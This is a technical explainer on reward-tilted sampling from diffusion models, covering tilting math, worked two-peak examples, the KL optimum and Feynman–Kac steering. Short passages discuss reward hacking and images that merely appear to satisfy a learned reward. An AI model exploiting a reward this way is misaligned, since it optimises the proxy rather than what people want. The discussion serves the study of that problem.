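# Reward-tilted sampling from diffusion models, and how far a reward captures what people want

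## Diffusion models, rewards and the reward-tilted distribution

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, molecules or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Its outputs resemble its training data, which is often close to what a user wants but not the same. Reward-tilted sampling is meant to narrow that gap. It uses a reward, which is a number that rates a finished output, to shift a trained model's probabilities towards outputs with high rewards. The model's original probabilities still matter, so an output that it would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward is very high.

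### How a diffusion model generates an output

Training starts from clean examples, which the developers deliberately spoil. They take an image x, fade it by a factor a_t, and add random Gaussian noise z of strength σ_t:

x_t = a_t x + σ_t z

The result, x_t, is a noisy state. At t = 0 it is the clean image, and at the final time T it is almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and the noise level and predicts the noise that was added. No network can do this perfectly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t.

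*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) proves that dividing that average by σ_t and flipping its sign gives the score, which is the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the density of noisy states at time t. The score is a vector rather than a rating, and at each noisy state it points towards nearby states that are more common at that noise level. It also gives the best guess at the clean image, which is (x_t + σ_t² × score) / a_t.

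Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts with pure noise. At each step it evaluates the network, moves the sample a short way along the score, adds a little fresh noise, and lowers the noise level. If the score is exact and the steps are small enough, the samples at every noise level, down to zero, have the same distribution as training images with that much noise added. The sampler does not retrace the path of any particular training image. In practice, the network only approximates the score and the sampler takes a limited number of steps, so the distribution of outputs differs somewhat from that of the training data. The base distribution, p(x), is the distribution of finished outputs that the pretrained model produces, including these errors.

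Many recent image generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity instead of a score. In the usual version, a noisy state lies on a straight line between a clean image and a noise pattern, and the velocity is the difference between the two. The sampler follows the average velocity from noise to image without adding fresh noise. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) explain in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* that every diffusion has, under mild conditions, a deterministic flow with the same distribution at each moment, and that one can add noise to any flow without changing those distributions, provided a score term corrects for it. The two methods are therefore nearly interchangeable, and the theory of tilting covers both.

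The network takes a prompt c as an extra input, learns the score for noisy images that go with that prompt, and produces samples from p(x|c). Developers often strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes blanking out the prompt in typically 10 percent of training examples, so that one network learns the score both with and without a prompt. During generation, the sampler subtracts the unprompted score from the prompted one, multiplies the difference by a weight ω, and adds the result to the unprompted score. A weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Larger weights make outputs follow the prompt more closely and vary less.

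### Why likely outputs are not always wanted outputs

An image can match its prompt and still be one that nobody would choose. For example, a dull, badly lit photograph of a dog on a beach satisfies the prompt "a dog on a beach". *The Principles of Diffusion Models* calls such outputs "on-condition but off-preference". A model that produces them is working as trained, because pretraining fits it to its data, where dull photographs are common.

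A diffusion model's own likelihood is a poor stand-in for quality, so information about what people want has to come from somewhere else. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) describes a sampler that looks, roughly, for the images to which the model assigns the highest probability density. It found images with far higher density than any ordinary sample. Depending on the noise level, these were blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurs, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood, and on a dataset of faces, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97 percent correlation with the amount of information in the image. Ordinary samplers never return these pictures in practice, because detailed images vastly outnumber them, so the finding concerns the peaks of the distribution, and typical samples look fine.

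The reward is a function r(x), or r(x, c) when it also depends on the prompt c. One natural choice is the log probability that an image classifier assigns to a label such as "dog". Another is the output of an aesthetic predictor, a network that rates how attractive an image looks. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give aesthetic ratings as a typical reason to adapt Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, and list counterparts in biology such as protein stability. Developers can also use a human-preference model like HPSv2, which learns from people's choices between images and takes the prompt into account.

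### The tilted distribution

Given a base distribution and a reward, the reward-tilted distribution (the tilt, for short) is

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

With a prompt c, p(x|c) and r(x, c) replace p(x) and r(x). The tilt strength, λ, sets how much the reward matters, and λ = 0 gives the base model. The normalising constant, Z, is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the base distribution, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Lu writes β for λ, while Uehara and colleagues use α = 1/λ, so a large α means a weak tilt.

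Some arithmetic shows how the formula behaves. Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, with the rewards and base probabilities below.

| Output | Reward | Base (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 66.9% | 16.1% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 14.9% | 72.0% |
| Z | | 1 | 1.35 | 5.60 |

At λ = 1 the common output A is still the most likely, although C has become about fifteen times as frequent as before. At λ = 2 the rare output C becomes the most likely, and B, which became more frequent at first, becomes less frequent again. An output with zero base probability would stay at zero for every λ, however high its reward, so tilting can only reweight outputs the model can already produce.

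Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the tilted distribution, because the constant cancels against Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so the effect of a given λ depends on the reward's scale, which differs between rewards. When the reward is the classifier's log probability, λ = 1 is the correct setting, because by Bayes' rule it gives exactly the distribution of the model's images that carry the label. For an aesthetic predictor, somebody has to choose λ by judgement, because a rating of 7 instead of 6 does not determine how many times more often the better picture should appear. Uehara and colleagues say only that the proper value depends on the task.

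Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, present the exponential form as the result of seeking high average reward while staying close to the base model. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The target distribution depends on this choice of measure.

Exponential tilting is much older than its use with image generators. Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions* as a common tool in rare-event simulation, where it makes rare events frequent enough to study, and in finance, where analysts tilt pricing distributions to model asset prices better. In statistics, it finds the distribution closest to the original among all those that satisfy certain constraints on their averages. Someone estimating the chance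 of a rare loss usually tilts the simulation to see more losses, then reweights the results to undo the tilt. Reward-tilted sampling, however, keeps the tilt because its purpose is to produce the tilted outputs.

### Tilting compared with picking the best

A simpler way to use a reward is to generate N outputs and keep the one with the highest reward. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this best-of-N sampling and describes it as remarkably strong in practice. But it doesn't sample from the reward-tilted distribution. In the three-output example, a batch of 10 contains C about 10 percent of the time, a batch of 100 about 63 percent, and a batch of 1,000 almost always. With enough draws, best-of-N therefore almost always returns C, even though the base model is 90 times as likely to generate A. The tilted distribution at λ = 1 returns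 C 15 percent of the time, however much computing power is used.

Kim and colleagues consider a set of candidate images weighted by exp(λ r(x)) and other factors. They show that as λ grows without limit, all of the weight moves to the single candidate with the highest reward, so sampling becomes the same as maximizing the reward over the candidates. At moderate λ the weight stays spread across candidates, which makes tilting useful when a user wants several varied outputs or when the reward is too crude to determine the choice alone.

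### Why the target is easy to write and hard to sample

The most direct way to sample from the tilt is to draw many outputs from the base model, weight each by exp(λ r(x)), and pick at random in proportion to the weights. Lu notes that this converges on the tilt as the number of draws grows. But if the base model rarely produces high-reward outputs, a few draws carry almost all the weight, so the method needs a large number of draws. With λ = 2 in the example, C should make up 72 percent of results, yet a batch of 50 draws contains no C about 60 percent of the time.

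It would be cheaper to use the reward during generation and redirect unpromising samples early. But generation passes through noisy states, and the reward normally applies only to finished images, an obstacle on which *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) concentrates. An aesthetic predictor built for clean photographs gives no meaningful number for a field of static. What the sampler needs instead is a forecast, the value function:

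V_t(x_t) = log E[ exp(λ r(x)) | x_t ]

The expectation is over all the finished outputs that x_t may still become. Lu shows that adding noise to the tilted distribution gives p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)) / Z, so its score is the base model's score plus the gradient of V_t. If V_t were known, we could sample exactly by adding this gradient to the score in the ordinary denoising procedure (strictly, the starting state must also be drawn from the tilted distribution at time T). Computing V_t is not feasible for real models, because it means averaging over every possible completion of every noisy state along the way. Practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate V_t.

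Classifier guidance, a common shortcut for sampling from the tilted distribution, can weight noisy states incorrectly. With the label reward and λ = 2, exp(λ r(x)) is the square of the classifier's probability. The correct factor for a noisy state is the average of this square over the images the state could become, but classifier guidance trains a classifier on noisy images and squares its output instead. Suppose one noisy state is equally likely to become an image the original classifier rates at 0.9 or one it rates at 0.1, while every image a second state could become is rated 0.5. The noisy classifier gives 0.5 for both states, so the shortcut assigns both a factor of 0.25. This is correct for the second state, but the correct factor for the first is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. Lu points out that the shortcut matches the true tilt only at λ = 1, and that classifier-free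 guidance has the same mismatch at any weight other than 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* reaches a compatible conclusion for deterministic samplers: even with exact scores and exact integration, guidance does not in general produce the tilted distribution that its formula suggests.

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) proves that sampling from the reward-tilted distribution can be computationally intractable even for certain simple quadratic rewards and even when the score is known exactly.

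### Steering and fine-tuning

There are two broad ways to sample from the tilted distribution. Inference-time steering leaves the model's weights fixed and changes only the sampling procedure. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines it this way for both image generators and diffusion language models. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the ordinary sampling procedure produces the tilted distribution.

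Uehara and colleagues explain that this kind of fine-tuning uses the reward itself as the training objective, instead of continuing training on new examples. Maximising the reward alone may carry the model too far from its pretrained version, so developers add a penalty for departing from it, and the ideal solution of the penalised problem is again the tilt. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) starts from steering and arrives at the same distribution. The choice between fine-tuning and steering is therefore largely about computation and flexibility. Steering adds computation to every output. Kim and colleagues report that a leading recent method, which generates lookahead samples to estimate future rewards, takes two to three times as long as plain sampling. Fine-tuning does most of its computation up front, but it commits the model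 to one reward and one tilt strength, whereas a user who steers can change either before the next image.

Both routes can fail in two ways. The sampler's outputs may follow some distribution other than the reward-tilted one. Or the sampler may reach the tilted distribution, but the reward may not capture what the person who asked for the output intended. Lu warns that a large λ risks reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any gain in what its designers meant it to measure. A more accurate sampler does not prevent this and may make it worse, because it more reliably finds the outputs that the reward overrates. A batch of bad images does not show which failure produced it, so one has to check separately whether the sampler reaches the tilted distribution and whether that distribution is what people want.

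## A two-peaked example: what the tilt does and what it means

To check whether a sampler has reached the tilted distribution, one needs to know what that distribution looks like, and for a real image model nobody can write it down. Moitra and colleagues use an example small enough to work out by hand. Each output is a single number x instead of an image. The base model produces these numbers in two equally large groups, one centred on −2 and the other on 2, and each group follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.7:

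p(x) = ½ N(−2, 0.7²) + ½ N(2, 0.7²)

The reward is r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)². It is highest at x = 2, where it equals zero, and falls with the square of the distance from 2, reaching −2.4 at x = −2. If x represents brightness, the model makes dark and bright images in equal numbers, and the user wants bright ones, but not too bright.

### Tilting the two peaks

Take one peak with centre m. Its density is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/0.98), where 0.98 is twice the variance, and tilting multiplies this by exp(−0.15λ(x − 2)²). The exponents add. Both are quadratic in x, so their sum is too, which means that the tilted peak is again a normal curve. Completing the square gives

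−(x − m)²/0.98 − 0.15λ(x − 2)² = −D(x − m′)²/0.98 − 0.15λ(m − 2)²/D

with D = 1 + 0.147λ and m′ = 2 + (m − 2)/D.

The first term on the right describes a normal curve with centre m′ and standard deviation 0.7/√D. The second term does not contain x, so it only scales the whole peak down. Narrowing the curve also reduces the area under it by a factor of √D. Altogether, tilting multiplies the mass of the peak by

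w = exp(−0.15λ(m − 2)²/D) / √D

At λ = 1, D is 1.147. The bright peak stays centred on 2, with w = 0.934. The dark peak's centre moves from −2 to −1.49, with w = 0.115. Each peak began with half the mass, so Z is the average of the two values of w, 0.524, and the dark peak's new share is 0.115/(0.115 + 0.934), or 11 percent. The same steps with D = 1.294 give the results for λ = 2.

| | λ = 0 (base) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
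|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dark peak | 50% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Centre of the dark peak | −2 | −1.49 | −1.09 |
| Centre of the bright peak | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of each peak | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Z | 1 | 0.524 | 0.450 |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| KL divergence from the base (nats) | 0 | 0.381 | 0.616 |

The last row follows from the two above it. The ratio of tilted to base density is exp(λ r(x))/Z. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the tilted distribution, so it equals λ times the average reward, minus log Z. At λ = 1 this is −0.264 + 0.645 = 0.381.

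Although the dark peak's centre moves, no individual output does. Within the dark group, the brighter images lose less probability than the darker ones, so the middle of what remains is brighter. At λ = 1, values between about −0.07 and 4.07 become more likely and all others become less likely, including the few that are too bright. (If closeness to the base means Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence, the best solution really does move each output.)

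Comparing only the rewards at the two centres would give the dark peak exp(−2.4)/(1 + exp(−2.4)), or 8.3 percent, which is too low. The exponential gives extra weight to the higher-reward images in the dark group, so the group's average weight is higher than that of its typical image. Samplers that score a noisy state by the reward of a single best guess at the clean image make the same kind of error.

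Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, give the corresponding formula for any mixture of normal peaks, in any number of dimensions, with any quadratic reward. They use it to test a fine-tuning method in which a model can approach a strong tilt through many weak ones, because tilting by λ = 1 twice is the same as tilting by λ = 2 once. Their base distribution has two equal peaks in a plane, at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the reward is four times the vertical coordinate. The exact tilt moves both peaks up by 2 units and leaves each with half of the mass.

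They conclude that their method recovers the target, but one of their own measurements is evidence against this. The mean squared error in the distribution's mean was 0.0043 for the base model and between 1.59 and 2.20 after fine-tuning. Using 200 small tilts instead of 20 made little difference. With an image model, they would have had no exact answer to compare with, and the error could easily have gone unnoticed.

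### Why the tilt is the optimum

The tilted distribution is the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q, it maximises

average of r under q − KL(q‖p)/λ

where KL(q‖p) is the KL divergence of q from the base. The proof, which Moitra and colleagues include for completeness, takes only a few lines. By definition, log p_λ(x) = log p(x) + λ r(x) − log Z. Substituting this into the KL divergence of q from the tilted distribution gives

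KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p) − λ × (average of r under q) + log Z

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

average of r under q − KL(q‖p)/λ = (log Z)/λ − KL(q‖p_λ)/λ

The left side is the quantity to maximise. On the right, (log Z)/λ is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p_λ) is never negative and is zero only when q = p_λ. So the maximum is (log Z)/λ, and only the tilted distribution p_λ attains it.

The proof requires Z to be finite. It always is when the reward has an upper limit, as it does here, because exp(λ r(x)) then has one too. Z can be infinite when the reward grows without limit. Suppose the user wanted outputs far from 2 and the reward were +0.15(x − 2)². Large values of x are very rare in the base distribution, but once λ reached about 6.8, their weights would grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrank. Z would then be infinite, and no tilted distribution would exist. This problem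 doesn't usually arise with images because pixel values have a fixed range, and a continuous reward on a bounded range has a maximum.

In the two-peaked example at λ = 1, the objective is the average reward minus the KL divergence from the base distribution. The base distribution scores −1.27, since its average reward is −1.27 and its KL divergence from itself is zero. Deleting the dark peak and leaving the bright one as it was raises the average reward to −0.07 but adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence, for a total of −0.76. The tilt scores −0.264 − 0.381 = −0.645, which equals log Z, as the proof shows it should. The tilt keeps some dark images because removing the last of them would increase the KL divergence by more than it would increase the average reward.

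At tilt strength λ, a small further increase in average reward therefore adds λ nats of KL divergence per unit of reward. In the example, going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 raises the average reward by 1.01 and the KL divergence by 0.38 nats. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 raises the average reward by only another 0.17 and the divergence by another 0.23 nats.

Without the KL term, the distribution with the highest average reward would put all its probability on x = 2. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, because always producing the best output maximises the average reward. They are writing about language models, but this part of the argument applies to any generative model, including an image model whose user asks for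 twenty pictures of a dog and wants them to differ.

### Reading the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues also show how to reach the same formula without optimising anything. Imagine a judge who looks at each output and either accepts or rejects it. The judge is not fully predictable and accepts output x with probability exp(r(x)). This is a valid probability only if r(x) is never above zero, which is why they assume a reward that is always negative. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of outputs that the judge has accepted:

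p(x | accepted) = p(x) exp(r(x)) / Z

In this reading, the base distribution is the prior, or what one expects before hearing the verdict. The factor exp(r(x)) is the likelihood of an "acceptable" verdict, and Z is the overall chance that the judge accepts a random output. With tilt strength λ, the acceptance probability is exp(λ r(x)). Korbak and colleagues use the more general term "optimality" for the verdict, and their example is judging that a text is not offensive.

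We can also apply the tilt by rejection sampling, in which we draw a number from the base distribution, keep it with probability exp(r(x)), and otherwise discard it and draw again. A number at exactly 2 is always kept, one at 0 is kept 55 percent of the time, and one at −2 only 9 percent. Out of 1,000 draws, about 500 come from each peak. About 467 of the bright images and 58 of the dark ones are kept, so dark images make up 58 of 525, the same 11 percent as before.

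At λ = 2 the probability of keeping an output is exp(r(x)) squared, which is the chance that two judges with identical standards, deciding independently, would both accept it. About 440 bright and 11 dark outputs are kept out of every 1,000. In this reading, a whole-number λ is the number of such judges who must all accept an output.

Many rewards can be positive, and then exp(r(x)) exceeds one and can't be a probability. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, a 2021 paper on robot control, subtracts the maximum reward first, which leaves the tilt unchanged. For the earlier three-output example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, this gives acceptance probabilities of 5, 14 and 100 percent at λ = 1, and one output in 15 is accepted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the alternative, which is to treat exp(r(x)) as a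 weight rather than a probability.

Being able to subtract a constant from the reward weakens the interpretation of exp(r(x)) as the probability that a judge accepts x. If the judge became half as likely to accept every output, Z would halve and the tilted distribution would stay the same. The tilt therefore depends only on how acceptable outputs are relative to one another. A developer who reads Z = 0.524 as "52 percent of our images are acceptable" needs an independent reason to think that exp(r(x)) is the real acceptance rate.

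### When the evidence is real

Korbak and colleagues take their framework from control theory. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets the probability that an action is "optimal" equal to the exponential of its reward. He concedes that this may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but justifies it because it produces a natural distribution over actions. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls the same step "a mathematical trick". In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from knowledge of how the evidence arose, whereas here it is chosen to fit a given reward into the formula.

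The two-peaked example can be turned into a case where the evidence is real. Suppose x is an unknown quantity, p(x) is our prior belief about it, and an instrument gives a reading of 2. If the instrument's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.83, the log likelihood of that reading is −0.15(x − 2)² plus a constant. The λ = 1 column of the table then gives the correct posterior, and there is an 11 percent chance that x belongs to the lower peak.

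The instrument also determines the correct value of λ. Using λ = 2 would be right after a second independent reading of 2, or with a more precise instrument whose errors had a standard deviation of 1.29. With only the original reading, λ = 2 counts the same evidence twice and gives 2.4 percent instead of the correct 11 percent. Moitra and colleagues list two image tasks of this kind, filling in missing regions and increasing resolution, where the known pixels are measurements of the picture to be recovered.

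The label reward can also be read literally if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, meaning that nine out of ten images it rates at 0.9 really have the label. The correct setting is again λ = 1, and an overconfident classifier distorts the result in much the same way as a wrong λ.

Suppose that −0.15(x − 2)² describes how much somebody likes an image of brightness x. The arithmetic is unchanged, but λ is a matter of judgement, as with the aesthetic predictor. Another developer might express the same taste on a scale twice as wide and get 2.4 percent dark images instead of 11 percent. Neither figure would be a mistake, because the "evidence" is an assumption that follows from the developer's choice.

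Rewards that a network learns from people's choices are of this second kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that in the standard Bradley–Terry model only differences between rewards matter, so a single reward has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that someone who only wants to pick the better output can use any transformation of the reward that still ranks outputs correctly. Tilting also depends on the rewards' scale, since doubling every reward preserves the ranking but cuts the share of dark images by more than three quarters. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

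*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tries to give a preference reward a literal meaning by calling an output "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an output is good is σ(r(x) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's reward and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The paper then replaces the reward with the logarithm of this probability.

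The change can be large. Suppose two outputs have rewards 2 and 4 points above the reference. People would prefer the first to the reference 88 percent of the time and the second 98 percent of the time, so learning that an output is good raises the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of only 1.1. The ordinary tilt at λ = 1 raises it by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. Somebody still has to pick the reference, but choosing a picture as the minimum standard is easier than choosing λ.

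A stronger objection comes from reinforcement learning. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues that exponentiated rewards do not give valid probabilities that an action is optimal. In simple test problems, algorithms built on them underestimated the probability of optimal actions and took actions that had no chance of being optimal. The problem is most serious for an agent that must explore to find out which actions are good. A sampler with a fixed reward does not need to explore in this way, so the tilt still solves the optimisation problem. But the objection does show that "optimality" in the formula need not have its ordinary meaning.

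Even a reward made entirely of probabilities can lack a literal reading. *TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses image generators that drop part of a prompt, for example by drawing only one of two requested objects. Its reward is high when the model assigns an image a higher probability given the full prompt than given each of its parts. The paper describes the tilt as conditioning on an optimality variable, but the reward is a difference of log probabilities, not the log probability of a verdict, and its strength is a free parameter.

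Their method still scored 0.519 for agreement between text and image on prompts from GenEval, a benchmark of simple object descriptions, compared with 0.507 for the best of the six alternatives. This small gain is little evidence about the exact tilt, because the sampler replaces the average over possible clean images with a single best guess and also simplifies the gradient. But it suggests that a reward can be useful without being evidence of anything in particular.

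### What happens to qualities that the reward ignores

Dividing the tilted probability of one output by that of another removes Z and leaves

p_λ(x) / p_λ(y) = [p(x) / p(y)] × exp(λ(r(x) − r(y)))

If x and y have the same reward, the last factor is one, so at every λ their relative frequency is the same as in the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives an equivalent formula, in which the log probability of each output is its base log probability plus the scaled reward and a constant.

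In the two-peaked example, −2 and 6 are equally far from 2 and both have a reward of −2.4. The base model is about 12 million times as likely to produce a value near −2 as one near 6. Because the rewards are equal, every tilted version has the same ratio, which comes entirely from the base model.

The same holds for any quality that the reward does not measure. Suppose that some images contain distorted hands and that the reward depends only on brightness. Among images with the same reward, tilting leaves the share with distorted hands unchanged.

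The overall share can still change a great deal, because tilting changes how many images there are at each level of reward. Suppose 10 percent of the dark images and 40 percent of the bright ones have distorted hands, and the defect is unrelated to brightness within each group. The base model then produces distorted hands in 25 percent of its images. This rises to 37 percent at λ = 1 and 39 percent at λ = 2. The reward doesn't measure hands, but tilting makes distorted ones more common because the base model associates the defect with brightness. The test by Pachebat and colleagues had no such association. Their reward depended only on height, which was unrelated to left-right position, so the two peaks kept their equal shares.

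This matters most when the ignored quality is the one people care about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) explains that one can condition a predictive model on what a camera shows but not directly on the facts behind it, so asking for footage of a diamond in a vault does not guarantee that there is a diamond. The paper counts fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a way of conditioning a model. By the same logic, tilting with a learned reward conditions on the reward network's output for an image, and that output may be just as high for an image that only appears to have the quality people want.

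The base model gives some protection here. If good images outnumber deceptive ones by 1,000 to 1 and both get the same reward, tilting leaves that ratio unchanged. The protection weakens quickly if the deceptive images get higher rewards. If their rewards are 5 points higher, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1 at λ = 1, and at λ = 2 the deceptive images outnumber the good ones by 22 to 1.

### What tilting cannot produce

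Tilting can only reweight outputs that the base model can already produce. The optimisation problem has the same limit, because putting any mass on an output with zero base probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

Conversely, if the reward is finite, an output that the base model can produce never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for a finite set of possible outputs and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few of them. But an output's probability can still become too small to matter in practice. At λ = 10, the dark peak in the example keeps about 0.006 percent of the mass, or one image in 17,000, so most users would never see an image from it.

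The same formula can express a preference or a ban, but it removes an output altogether only if the reward is minus infinity. Korbak and colleagues describe such a filter for a chatbot that must never swear. Every reply containing a curse gets zero probability, and all other replies keep their original proportions relative to each other.

In principle, the tilt can favour any brightness in the two-peaked example, because normal densities are never exactly zero. In practice, the base model limits it much more tightly. Suppose the user wanted a brightness of 10 and the reward were −0.15(x − 10)². At λ = 1, nearly all the mass would gather in a peak centred on 3.03, so the images would be somewhat brighter than before but nowhere near 10. Moving that peak to 9 would take a λ of about 48. The base model produces values above 9 about four times in 10²⁴ draws, so a sampler that draws from it and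 discards unsuitable samples would practically never find one.

If the reward doesn't measure a quality, the tilted model inherits every gap the base model has in it. For example, if the base model never generates a certain kind of building, no tilt will add it, and high rewards on the other images don't show that it is missing. Changing the reward to favour that kind of building would not help, because there would be no images of it to favour. The base model would need further training on images of such buildings.

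The limit can also be used to detect a faulty sampler. Steering can push a noisy state into a region the network was not trained on, and the finished image may then be one that the base model would never have made. Such an image is outside the tilted distribution however high its reward, so a sampler that regularly produces such images is not sampling from that distribution correctly.

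## Feynman–Kac steering: selecting among partly denoised samples

A sampler that only selects among the base model's outputs can't produce an image the base model would never make. The simplest such sampler weights k finished outputs by w = exp(λ r(x)) and then resamples them, which means picking among them at random in proportion to their weights. This is importance sampling, and how large k must be depends on how uneven the weights are.

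### Effective sample size

The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size, or ESS:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size (ESS) of k weighted outputs equals k when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single output has all the weight. Four outputs with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the weight have an ESS of 1.9, so they are worth about as much as two equally weighted draws.

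For a large batch, ESS/k approaches Z(λ)²/Z(2λ), where Z(λ) is the normalising constant at tilt strength λ, because the average weight approaches Z(λ) and the average squared weight, the mean of exp(2λ r(x)), approaches Z(2λ). For the two-peaked example at λ = 1, the ratio is 0.524²/0.450, or about 61 percent. A thousand draws therefore have an effective sample size of about 610, so importance sampling is adequate here.

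But an image has many more qualities than one number can describe. Suppose each output is twenty independent numbers, all from the two-peaked distribution, and the reward is the sum of their twenty rewards. The weights multiply, so the ratio is now 0.61 to the power of 20, about 0.005 percent, and a million draws give an effective sample of about 52. Each number needs the same mild adjustment as before, but very few outputs are good in nearly all twenty respects. Real images don't divide neatly into independent parts, so the exact figure means little, but the example shows how quickly the number of draws needed can grow.

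### Selecting before the images are finished

Feynman–Kac steering applies sequential Monte Carlo, an older family of statistical methods, to diffusion models. It makes several smaller selections during denoising, so it can drop poor candidates before finishing them. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, which is designed to work with any reward, including one without a usable gradient. It is named after the Feynman–Kac formula, which deals with averages over random paths that accumulate weights.

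The procedure has five steps:

1. Start k samples, called particles, from independent noise.
2. Denoise them for a while in the ordinary way, with the model unchanged.
3. For each particle, take the network's prediction of the finished image and compute the reward of that prediction. This is the intermediate reward.
4. Convert the intermediate rewards into weights, called potentials, and resample k particles in proportion to them. Promising particles are likely to be copied, and others disappear.
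5. Continue denoising. Copies of the same particle receive different fresh noise, so they drift apart. Repeat the selection at a few later steps, and use the reward of the actual image at the end.

A flow-matching model normally adds no noise during generation, so two copies of a partly denoised sample would stay identical. Steering such a model requires the equivalent noisy version of its sampler.

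Each selection multiplies the probability of a particle's path by the potential at that step. To sample from the tilted distribution, the potentials along every path must therefore multiply to exp(λ r(x)), where x is the finished image. Importance sampling does this by setting every potential except the last to 1. Another choice, the difference potential, is the exponential of λ times the change in intermediate reward since the last selection. Suppose a particle's intermediate reward starts at 0, rises to 0.5 and then 1.2, and the finished image has a reward of 0.9. The changes are 0.5, 0.7 and −0.3, which add up to 0.9, so the potentials multiply to exp(0.9λ). The last potential corrects for the intermediate reward of 1.2, which was too high.

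Singhal and colleagues also propose a max potential, which uses the highest intermediate reward the particle has reached so far. The last potential then has to divide out all the earlier ones. For example, at λ = 10, a particle with an intermediate reward of 1 at four selections accumulates a factor of exp(40), although the tilt is only exp(10). In a very large population, enough low-reward particles survive the early selections for the last potential to restore the balance, but with only four particles, the low-reward ones have usually been eliminated by then, and reweighting can't bring them back. In the experiments, the max potential gave better prompt fidelity than the difference potential at the same λ, but less varied particles.

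Selection also depends on the quality of the intermediate rewards. The network's prediction is an average over all the images that a noisy state could become, and early in generation this average is a blur whose reward poorly predicts that of the finished image. Ideally, selection would use the value function V_t. We can approximate it by generating several completions of each particle and taking the logarithm of their average exponentiated reward, or by training a network to predict the exponentiated reward from noisy states. Singhal and colleagues tested a trained intermediate reward on a model that they steered towards one of 1,000 image classes. With four particles and the difference potential, the average probability that a classifier assigned to the requested class rose from 0.59 to 0.88. The trained reward also supplied gradients to the sampler, so better selection explains only part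 of the increase.

### Many particles and few particles

As the number of particles goes to infinity, their distribution converges to the reward-tilted distribution for any intermediate rewards, as long as the potentials satisfy the product rule. Poor intermediate rewards only increase the number of particles needed. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a good approximation with four or eight particles, which is as many as people have the compute for when each one is an image.

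With so few particles, resampling is biased because the weights compare the particles only with one another. If all four are poor, resampling still selects one of them, whereas the exact tilt would rarely produce any of them. In the two-peaked example, all four draws are dark one time in 16, so importance sampling with four draws returns a dark image at least that often. The correct share at λ = 2 is 2.4 percent. Particles from the same run may also share an ancestor, so they aren't independent draws.

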